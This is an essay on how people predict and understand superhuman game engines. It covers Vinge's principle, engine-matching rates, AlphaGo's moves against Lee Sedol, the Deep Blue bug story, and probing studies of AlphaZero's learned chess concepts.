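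Yudkowsky compares predicting the winner of a game without predicting the moves to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction but confidently expects to arrive. We usually predict things by starting from the present and working forward, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes we can skip the steps in between. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, it will show heads again after a hundred minutes, but the same rule also gives its face at every minute before then. The passenger can predict only the destination, and can do so without knowing where the drive starts. They just have to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

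### Why no one can predict every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the reason why the moves stay unpredictable. Applied to Deep Blue, the argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves themselves, and would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
2. A weaker player cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
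3. So a weaker player cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

The principle applies only to games too complicated for people to play perfectly. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better than they can. The principle also holds only when people predict moves without a machine's help, since anyone can run a second copy of an engine with the same settings and read off its move.

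A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, and so could predict every move. This is right in principle, but Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second in 2018, and a person working through one position a minute without rest would need about 114 years to reproduce one second of that search. So the second step of the argument holds only for what people can do in a reasonable time. The reader suspects that the engine is merely faster than we are, and the argument doesn't rule this out, because it would work equally well for an opponent whose only advantage was speed.

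### Deep Blue and its random double

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names the state of mind of someone facing a smarter agent, who becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. This is possible because we can't follow every line of play to its end. If we could, a forecast of the moves would also give us a forecast of the result, since the moves determine it. According to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the rules of chess fix a vast structure of possible games, but nobody can work out all of it. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence about a part of that structure we haven't worked out.

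Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might play, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The spectator then has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

An invented example shows how the two expectations differ. Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and the spectator thinks the sacrifice has a 2 per cent chance of working. They expect Deep Blue to play it 90 per cent of the time if it would work and 0.1 per cent of the time if it would fail. The overall probability of the sacrifice is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.9 per cent, so RandomBlue plays it 1.9 per cent of the time whether it would work or not.

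| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the sacrifice if it works | 90% | 1.9% |
| Chance of playing it if it fails | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Spectator's forecast before the move | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance that the sacrifice works, once played | 95% | 2% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. When Deep Blue gives up its queen, the spectator concludes that the sacrifice is almost certainly good. When RandomBlue does the same, the spectator learns nothing about the position and expects it to lose. Even a small chance of a blunder each turn also adds up over a game. If the spectator assigns just 5 per cent probability each turn to moves that are in fact blunders, RandomBlue has a 13 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 40) of playing 40 moves without one.

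A spectator's belief that Deep Blue is a strong player is a belief about why Deep Blue chooses the moves it does. That belief is not contained in the spectator's probabilities for its next move.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the same companion, describes the attitude that goes with this belief. When Magnus Carlsen plays a move that looks bad, a club player looks for what they have missed. The page calls Carlsen "instrumentally efficient" relative to the club player, meaning that the club player cannot predict any way in which Carlsen's play falls short. This takes a large gap in skill, because we can sometimes correctly spot a blunder by someone only moderately better than us. Carlsen is not efficient relative to Stockfish, which can find his mistakes.

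By this definition, the engines are not efficient relative to people in some positions, such as blocked positions for Stockfish and doomed rings of stones for KataGo. Doubting one's own analysis is a good rule against a strong engine, except in the kinds of position where the engine has a known weakness.

### How often people do predict the move

Vinge's principle rules out predicting every move, but people can predict many of them in chess. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared engines' choices with the moves of amateurs rated from 1,100 to 1,900 on Lichess. They used nine sets of about 500,000 positions each, leaving out opening moves and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Versions of Stockfish that looked between 1 and 15 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) chose the amateur's move 33 to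 41 per cent of the time, and the best version of Leela Chess Zero did so 46 per cent of the time. A random guess among 35 legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

The researchers wanted to know how well engines predict people, but the rate of agreement is the same in both directions. If Stockfish and an amateur choose the same move in 41 per cent of positions, an amateur who guesses that Stockfish will play the move they would choose themselves is right 41 per cent of the time.

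For stronger players there are estimates from Kenneth Regan's statistical model of move choice. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate the reasonable moves in each position, then fitted a formula for how often players of a given rating choose each one:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}$$

Here δ_i is how much worse move *i* is than the engine's top-ranked move, measured in pawns on a scale that compresses large differences. The probability that the player chooses the top-ranked move is *p*₀, and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The number *s* measures how well the player notices small differences between moves, and *c* measures how consistently the player avoids bad ones.

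For a player rated 2,500, a typical grandmaster, *s* is about 0.10 and *c* about 0.50. In a level position with only two sensible moves, the formula gives the grandmaster a 66 per cent chance of choosing the engine's top move if the other is a tenth of a pawn worse, and an 87 per cent chance if it is a full pawn worse. With five moves of nearly equal value, each has about a 20 per cent chance of being chosen.

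In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) applied the model to positions from games between engines. It projects that a player rated 2,500 would choose Rybka's top-ranked move in 48 to 50 per cent of them. The figure is 54.5 per cent for games between teams that combined people and computers, because the people steered those games into positions where only one move would do. Even a player rated 3,050, stronger than any human, would match Rybka only 57 to 60 per cent of the time in the engine games.

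These are projections from a model, and Rybka at the search depth used was only about as strong as a good grandmaster. The rate for today's Stockfish may differ, but it is reasonable to think that a grandmaster would choose its move about half the time. At that rate, if each move were an independent guess, the chance of naming 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. Predicting some of the engine's moves this way is therefore consistent with Vinge's principle.

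A person might predict an engine's move better by trying to guess it than by choosing the move they would play themselves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found something similar when predicting human moves. Their network Maia, trained on human games to predict what people play, matched amateurs' moves up to 53 per cent of the time, more often than the much stronger Leela. Adding a tree search made Maia's predictions worse. Playing well and predicting a player are partly separate skills. Equal strength doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the strongest Stockfish and Leela versions in the study chose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions.

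Some correct predictions are more informative than others. As Regan explains in the University at Buffalo's *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, strong players are far more likely to find a move that stands out clearly, so matching an engine on such a move means much less than matching it on a close choice. Someone could predict every recapture and still miss all the moves that make the engine better than they are.

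The International Chess Federation looks for cheats by relying on people's inability to match engines' moves consistently. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes how the federation uses Regan's model to calculate how many matches to expect from an honest player of a given strength. Suppose the model predicts 100 matches in 200 positions, with an even chance of a match in each. The standard deviation is then about 7, and a player raises suspicion at roughly four standard deviations above the average, or about 129 matches. If grandmasters could predict engines reliably, a high count would not be evidence of cheating. Turk and Polson also point out that the total does not show which moves matched. A cheat who consults an engine only in the hardest positions, and plays a little worse elsewhere, can have the same total as an honest player.

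### Goals and track records

Predicting that an agent will get what it wants takes evidence of its ability, since a beginner wants to win at chess too. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* comments that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but we expect him to beat ordinary masters again because his record shows that he can.

The same reader sees nothing mysterious in predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. They can't predict the heating because they don't know what the weather will be or how many people will come in, whereas a chess spectator has all the relevant facts but can't work out what follows from them.

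Another comment compares Kasparov to a pinball, whose path is hard to calculate but which always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A reply points out that we could predict where the ball ends up if we knew the probability of each bounce, but to predict that Kasparov will win, we would also need to know that he is trying to. RandomBlue supports the reply, since it chooses moves with the same probabilities as the player it copies and still loses.

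Much of our confidence about who will win comes from a system's past results, as becomes clear when the conditions change. Everyone who followed Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo knew that KataGo's moves were aimed at winning, yet Shin did better than experts in Korea had expected. KataGo had no record against a player of his strength under those conditions. The adversarial attacks are a worse case because the record was misleading. Given KataGo's results against professionals, anyone would have bet on it against an amateur, but an amateur using such an attack won.

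The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends the Stockfish example to AI systems that act in the real world. It argues that the smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict what they will do and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals. This is plausible as a conditional, but to use it we need to know how capable a system is and what its goals are. We know both for Stockfish from a huge number of games and from published code, but a new kind of agent has no track record.

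Other evidence can also show that a system is competent, but it falls well short of the near-certainty we have about Stockfish. Before Deep Blue had played anyone, its programmers could see from the way it searched that it would try to win. Arbital also gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could tell from how efficiently the cables carry power that the machine's builders were highly intelligent, and still not know what it was for.

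### Is a known destination enough?

A person who knows only that an engine plays to win and nearly always succeeds can still rule out most of the ways the game might end. They can also make predictions about cases they have never seen. For instance, they can predict that the engine would still win from a different opening, just as the passenger would still reach the airport from another part of the city. They also know how to respond to a surprise, which distinguishes their idea of Deep Blue from their idea of RandomBlue.

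But the example of Mr. G shows how little the spectator knows about intelligence itself. The spectator's ideas of Kasparov and Mr. G differ only in the odds of winning. Descartes could not tell his many-sided figures apart by picturing them, but he could still distinguish them by their definitions. The spectator has no such definition, because all they know about being "better at chess" is that the better player is likely to win.

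I think we should judge the two parts of "a smarter agent with a fixed goal" differently. The spectator fully understands checkmate, so they have a positive conception of the goal and of an agent that chooses its moves to reach it. But they conceive of what makes the agent smarter only through its relation to an outcome.

The AI researcher Abram Demski describes a similar split in *Vingean Agency* (2022). Demski imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob expects her plans to be at least as good as the best one he can think of, and he can narrow down what she will do only by asking what would serve her goals. He understands her purely as a "goal-seeking force". He gains little from modeling her beliefs separately, because his best guess about what she believes is whatever he believes himself. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes there is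 probably cheese on the left.

This kind of agency disappears once Bob can predict Alice. Demski knows how ants find the food in a house, so from Demski's point of view the ants have little of this agency, though it's often convenient to think that they simply find the food. One commenter doubts that this is a problem, because we could in principle predict that a helium balloon will rise by calculating the path of every molecule, and nobody thinks this makes density a flawed concept. Demski replies that the standard theory of rational choice describes agents from the viewpoint of someone who can already predict all their decisions. It therefore leaves out how agents look to an observer who can't, much as a theory of balloons that tracked every molecule would leave out temperature.

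Demski describes a spectrum with Alice at one end and a creature that Bob can predict completely at the other. An engine is somewhere in between for a grandmaster, who foresees about half its moves, can explain some of the others afterwards, and occasionally knows something about the position that the engine has missed. A complete beginner is much closer to Bob's situation with Alice. So the people who see an engine most purely as a goal-seeking force are those who understand its play least, and premise 3 needs people who understand more than that. A spectator who trusts a strange sacrifice because Stockfish played it has good reason to think it works, but has to study the position to find out why.

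## What expert observers understood of surprising moves

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, professional Go players tried to explain its moves during the games. Lee held 18 world titles and had expected an easy victory, as Lee (2024) recalls in *8 years later*. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth both became famous. Experts called both brilliant, but only AlphaGo's has stood up to later analysis. The experts soon knew who had won each game, and people easily find reasons to admire a winner's moves. To judge whether people can recognize the merit of an engine's move after seeing it, we have to distinguish what they worked out by studying the position from what they inferred from the result.

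### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Go players count lines inward from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line are good for securing territory along the edge, while those on the fourth are better for influence, meaning strength that faces the centre and helps in later fights. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Halina (2021) quotes the proverb that players learn, "high move for influence, low move for territory".

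A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent usually pushes along underneath, gaining territory at the edge while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, where each stone the opponent adds has two empty points beneath it. At move 37 AlphaGo, playing Black, used it against one of Lee's stones on the fourth line, placing its own stone on the fifth. Each stone Lee added there would have three points beneath it, which was too much territory to give up according to conventional teaching. AlphaGo had also turned away from a group of its own stones in the lower half of the board to play there.

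Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, was commentating in English with Chris Garlock, the editor of an American Go magazine. Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the move wrongly. He called the move very surprising, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. Neither could say whether it was good. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

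Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had advised its developers since then. He said the move struck him as odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he repeatedly called it beautiful.

Fan gave this account after AlphaGo had won, so we can't be sure how much he saw in those ten seconds. He had played AlphaGo many times and may well have recognised something the commentators missed. But he described an impression of how the stones fitted together, which other players couldn't check.

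### Praise after the win

Redmond's opinion also rose after the game. Google quotes him that day as seeing "great beauty" in the opening, but this praises the opening as a whole and doesn't explain any single move. Some press coverage treated AlphaGo's win as proof that move 37 was good. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Demis Hassabis says move 37 played a decisive role in the win.

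Other professionals explained the win without mentioning move 37. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean commentator, thought Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes late in the game, when he was short of time. A viewer in the online discussion *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reported that Myungwan Kim, commentating for the American Go Association, could find no mistakes by Lee except perhaps a missed chance to start a fight at the top. Lee said he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game.

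Stronger engines have since shown that move 37 was good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But KataGo's main developer notes that the engine's evaluation hardly changes over this move and the next few. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. So the experts who came to admire the move were right about its quality, but Hassabis seems to have inferred from the win that it was decisive. AlphaGo would probably have won with another good move too.

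### One chance in ten thousand

After the match, Google announced that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. Dean explains that the figure comes from the version of AlphaGo's policy network that had learned only to imitate strong players. Checking an estimate this small would require putting tens of thousands of players in the same position.

The figure also doesn't measure a move's quality. Strong players would never consider most legal moves in a typical Go position, so a terrible move could easily have the same probability as move 37. Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78, which turned out to have a refutation.

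The move's low probability counted against it, because AlphaGo's search used the imitation network to decide which moves to try. This contradicts a version of the story people sometimes tell, in which AlphaGo knew that no human would play the move and chose it for that reason. Suppose the best move so far has an average value of 0.10, and the search treats an untried move as worth 0. Under the selection rule described earlier, with its constant set to 1, the bonus for an untried move is its probability times the square root of the number of simulations. At a probability of 0.0001, the bonus reaches 0.10 only after about a million simulations. This number is only illustrative, because AlphaGo's settings were different. But a move with such a low probability can be chosen only if the search tries it and its value then stays high in further simulations.

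A recent version of KataGo's network gives the same move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. At that probability, the search in this example would try the move within its first few simulations. KataGo learned from self-play rather than human games, so it did not learn the human habit of avoiding the fifth line. Fan later said that AlphaGo's decisions were free of human tradition and teaching. That describes KataGo better than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, whose search had to overcome what its policy network had learned from human games.

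KataGo's developer also explains why the value of move 37 is hard to put into words. The move involves no critical tactics, and a professional can easily see the likely sequences and the shapes they lead to, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. He doubts that any verbal explanation would really help. He thinks professionals who now find such moves natural have mostly retrained their intuition by practising with engines. If he is right, experts can learn to see that move 37 is good without being able to say much about why.

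### Lee's wedge

Playing White in the fourth game, Lee took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, planning to invade it at the last moment. He had been trying this strategy since the second game, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). The invasion depended on move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones to separate them).

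AlphaGo replied with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's explanation that the value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79. The estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played the strange moves described earlier, which put it further behind, and it resigned after move 180.

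Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" that day and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li, a Chinese world champion, reportedly called it divine. But Redmond kept thinking about the position, and Garlock reports that by the next day he was convinced the move did not work, although it had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal error.

Others doubted the wedge even sooner. Within hours of the game, a contributor to apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, wrote that Kim and another professional, Haylee, had failed to make it work against correct replies, though another contributor had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie found variations that favoured Lee. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports the doubters, as the engine answers the wedge with a calm move and keeps a comfortable lead.

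The professionals who rejected the wedge did so even though it had just won the game. Their rejection is better evidence of understanding than praise for move 37, because the result suggested that the wedge was sound. They also saw something that AlphaGo had missed.

IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's outing so that AlphaGo's developers could look for a technical fault. They found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou said the only "bug" was Lee's ingenious move. In a statement in beSUCCESS, DeepMind's side described holes in AlphaGo's knowledge that are hard to find through internal testing.

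The 1 in 10,000 probability is part of the explanation. The contributor who had reported Kim's and Haylee's doubts also pointed out in that forum discussion that AlphaGo's search would hardly have examined the wedge before Lee played it. But AlphaGo could search for a reply once the stone was on the board, and its value network still gave a favourable estimate at move 79. The network must have misjudged the positions that followed, much as KataGo's value network later misjudged surrounded rings of stones.

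### Kasparov and the bug

According to a popular story about Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, a bug left the program unable to choose a move at one point in the first game, so it picked one at random. Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of great foresight, lost his confidence, and went on to lose the match.

The claim about the bug has a good source in Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, who described it to the statistician Nate Silver for Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. The claim about Kasparov's reaction is weaker. According to Boyd, of the University of Houston, Silver argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". Campbell's own view, quoted in MacSurfer (2012), was more cautious: the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Boyd thinks we will never fully know how the move affected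 Kasparov.

The move did not affect the result of the first game. Deep Blue was already losing when it moved its rook on move 44, and the game ended after Kasparov's next move. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, describe him as exuberant when he spoke to the audience afterwards. Their detailed report, written soon after the match, does not mention a bug.

According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the second game is the one that shook Kasparov. Deep Blue could have won material by advancing its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. He said the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that people might have been choosing its moves. He couldn't understand how a program that found such a move could also miss what he called an easy draw at the end of the game.

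Later accounts have mixed up the two games. TIME says the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating may have been the random one. Finley, writing fifteen years after the match, says the bug caused a move that grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had praised as a refined way of "defending while ahead". Deep Blue was not ahead when it made its random move in the first game, and Seirawan's description fits the bishop move in the second.

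Schaeffer and Plaat explain the bishop move as the result of ordinary search. Deep Blue searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. As it searched deeper, the score for the queen move fell, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept Deep Blue's gains without giving Kasparov that play. Deep Blue could find this difficult move and still miss the draw at the end because the draw required a longer sequence than it could search.

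Kasparov was therefore right that the bishop move was good, but he misunderstood how the machine had found it. This mistake may have led him to resign the second game, which he could have drawn by perpetual check. Chess players on the internet soon found the draw, and his team told him the next day. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, blames the resignation on his awe at the machine's calculating ability. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, so a draw in that game would have made it 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same.

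The bug story would be an example of someone finding depth in a random move, but the evidence that Kasparov did so is weak. The bishop move is a better-documented case, in which an expert recognised a good move but drew the wrong conclusion about what had produced it.

### Explanations that other players can check

Under Vingean uncertainty, a spectator can trust a strong engine's surprising moves without understanding them. Praise for such a move after a win may be very weak evidence that the move was sound. Suppose commentators praise a winner's surprising move 90 per cent of the time if it was sound and 80 per cent of the time if it was not. Their praise then raises the probability that the move was sound from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

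Google's log of the fifth game shows how hard it was to judge AlphaGo's moves even after the result was known. It describes an early move that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative and effective new idea. Redmond thought the apparent mistake was move 48. In later commentary, Fan described move 48 as a severe cut and move 58 as the puzzling choice.

Explanations that another player could prove wrong are better evidence of understanding. In September 2016, Fan published commentaries on all five games, with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They had AlphaGo's evaluations to work with, as Garlock (2016) notes in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, so their explanations were not independent of the engine. But many of these explanations are sequences of moves that any strong player can check.

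In the commentary on the fifth game, Fan writes that AlphaGo's move 40 "surpassed our imagination", although everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it. He explains that the move loosely connected AlphaGo's weak or undeveloped groups on both sides of the board, limited Lee's prospects at the top and began to enclose the centre. Another professional could dispute any of these points, for example by showing that Black could still separate the groups.

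Fan's explanation of move 60 is more precise. AlphaGo played a stone directly against one of Lee's at the bottom of the board. Professionals already knew this kind of move, and their research had shown that it fails if White plays it too early, because Black has a strong counterattack. Fan shows that the same counterattack fails in the new position, because one of White's forcing moves during the sequence revives a group of apparently dead white stones on the left. He can explain both when the move works and when it doesn't, which is close to being able to use the idea in a new game.

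The commentary also shows that professionals who could explain many of AlphaGo's moves afterwards sometimes failed to predict what it would do next. Fan considers a different 43rd move for Lee. Nearly all other commentators expected AlphaGo to answer it with an aggressive move, but AlphaGo's own analysis recommended a quiet extension.

### Was move 37 creative?

In a documentary about the match, Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He also said AlphaGo had shown him that some human moves people considered creative were conventional. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still describes the move as "a single creative play".

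Dean, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning at Cornell, is more impressed by how ordinary the parts were. AlphaGo combined networks that recognise patterns with a search method that Go programs had used since the 2000s. The imitation network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. Self-play training raised this to 85 per cent, but AlphaGo still needed search to become superhuman. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it a very simple program. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* gives the sceptical conclusion some people draw from such descriptions, that move 37 was just an unexpected output from an algorithm that maximises its chance of winning.

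Halina examines the question using standards from animal psychology. When some ravens first see food hanging from a long string, they pull up a length, hold it down with a foot and repeat until they reach the food. Psychologists who call this insight usually think the bird has to try out actions in its head before acting, and has to understand properties of objects that apply in other situations too.

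According to Halina, AlphaGo has the first ability, because its search tries out moves before it plays one, but it lacks the second. Tibetan Go awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board, and a human Go player can adjust to this after hearing the rule once. AlphaGo could not play this variant successfully, because it learned only standard Go.

But Halina still credits AlphaGo with what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes how people think about a problem instead of combining familiar ideas. She suggests that proverbs help people learn Go but also make some good moves hard to see. In a classic experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few thought of emptying the box and tacking it up as a shelf, because they saw it only as a container. A player who has learned that high moves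 are for influence may likewise miss what a stone on the fifth line can do.

Dean and Halina agree on how AlphaGo works. They differ mostly on whether "creative" describes a result or the process behind it. Halina sees AlphaGo's use of search to find move 37 as evidence of creativity, because search does the job that imagining does in the raven. Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 meets that standard, although KataGo rates other moves about as highly. If creativity also requires knowledge that carries over to unfamiliar problems, AlphaGo was not creative.

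Transformational creativity is harder to attribute to AlphaGo alone. The move broke a rule that people had taught for generations, and it was people who then had to rethink it. The move is fairly ordinary by the standards of KataGo's network, so the move's originality depends partly on what human players were used to.

A description of AlphaGo as pattern recognition plus search explains how the program could arrive at move 37, but it applies to every other move the program played as well. A Go player who wants to know why the fifth line was a good place for that stone needs to know what the networks had learned about Go.

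## What was found inside AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

What AlphaZero's network has learned about chess affects its output only through its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have searched these activations for chess concepts, first for ones people already knew and later for ones people seemed not to know. They then tried to teach some of the new concepts to four grandmasters. That experiment tests the third degree of understanding, in which a person uses a machine's idea to find a move in a new position.

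### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything like a human understanding of chess by playing only against itself. They started with concepts that a program can calculate from a position. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others are scores, such as mobility, which measures how freely a side's pieces can move. They took some of these from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation formula and programmed another 116 themselves.

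They then tested whether a linear probe could recover each concept from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To train a probe for mobility, the researchers ran 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activations *z* and the mobility score *c* for each. They then chose the weights *w* and a constant *b* to make this quantity as small as possible:

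$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^{\top}z_i+b-c_i\right)^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The first term is the average squared error of the probe's estimates. The second adds up the sizes of the probe's weights, which pushes the probe to rely on as few activations as possible. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns its total into a probability. The network's own weights don't change.

A probe this simple can't compute much about chess by itself. If it estimates mobility well in positions outside its training set, the network has probably already done most of the calculation. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw description of the board and on a network with random weights. Those probes did poorly on many concepts that probes could read from the trained network.

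The researchers repeated the process for every layer and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. For many concepts, the probes scored poorly until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. In the trained network, their scores rose through the first ten of its twenty main blocks of layers and then levelled off. Scores for one concept, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, kept rising through the later blocks.

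McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result. The simplest version of their formula used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about training step 128,000, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's estimate were close to the ones beginners learn, though nobody had given AlphaZero those values.

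When the formula included broader concepts, material and space (how much of the board a side controls) began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility contributed only after step 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from about step 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, reached a similar account before seeing the other results, by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the one from step 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth and lost material in exchanges. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and Kramnik thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety. By step 128,000, AlphaZero was better at telling which attacks would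 succeed. It could accept a piece that the earlier version sacrificed for an attack, defend, and win with the extra material.

Human players and AlphaZero reached the same concepts by different routes. Before 1800, nearly all recorded games began with White moving the king's pawn two squares. Players later varied their first moves more, and by the end of the twentieth century the variety in top-level play was equivalent to an even choice among about four moves. AlphaZero's policy network initially gave nearly equal probabilities to all 20 legal first moves, then narrowed to the equivalent of an even choice among about seven.

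### What a successful probe leaves open

McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes show correlation, not causation. Each block of layers in AlphaZero's network adds its output to the activations it received instead of replacing them, so information computed early can easily pass through later blocks without affecting the move.

Stockfish's concept of imbalance, which adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces, may be an example. A probe can read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the policy and value outputs. Imbalance also adds almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. Probing only the early layers might have suggested that AlphaZero judges positions partly by imbalance.

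Researchers have to change a network's activations and see whether the output changes to find out whether the network uses a piece of information, as Jenner and colleagues did when they tested Leela's network for look-ahead. Information that the network uses still may not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles where Leela's earlier layers favored a winning move but later layers replaced it with another. McGrath and colleagues also studied AlphaZero's network without its search, so the concepts they found may not explain a move when the search result differed from the network's first guess.

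Another problem is that a probe might detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, which shuffles the starting squares of the pieces behind the pawns. Familiar openings no longer occur, but strategic concepts still apply, such as the outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects a knight. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts.

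Lomasov and colleagues studied a different network from AlphaZero, the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Probes trained on ordinary chess positions recognised outposts with 84 per cent accuracy in ordinary chess but 72 per cent in Chess960, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. Accuracy fell for every concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their listed results show falls of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding.

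Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The probes may have learned features of ordinary positions that often accompany an outpost, while the network represents outposts in Chess960 in some other way. Training new probes on Chess960 positions alone barely improved their recognition of outposts, but 40 examples per concept is very few. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, closer to amateur level, so this experiment doesn't show how a network that plays both games very well would represent an outpost.

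Lomasov and colleagues also found that the six concepts became harder to read in deeper layers. The best probes were 80 to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent by the fifteenth of the 18 layers. They see this as a drift towards "alien" representations. But layers near the output have to produce a move, and may no longer carry concepts that earlier layers have already used.

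AlphaZero's later layers are hard to interpret too. Most probe scores levelled off halfway through the network, so McGrath and colleagues suggested that the later layers either select moves or compute something not on their list of concepts. They also used an automatic method to break activations into recurring patterns, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

This matters for premise 3. The probes showed that AlphaZero's network contains much of what good human players know, but AlphaZero beats those players. Whatever makes it better probably includes things that nobody had thought to program as a concept, and probes cannot detect those.

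### Searching for concepts without names

Several of the same researchers later looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and they represent it as a vector, or direction, in AlphaZero's activations. They count both new ideas and new combinations of familiar ideas as superhuman knowledge, but not advantages that come purely from computing power.

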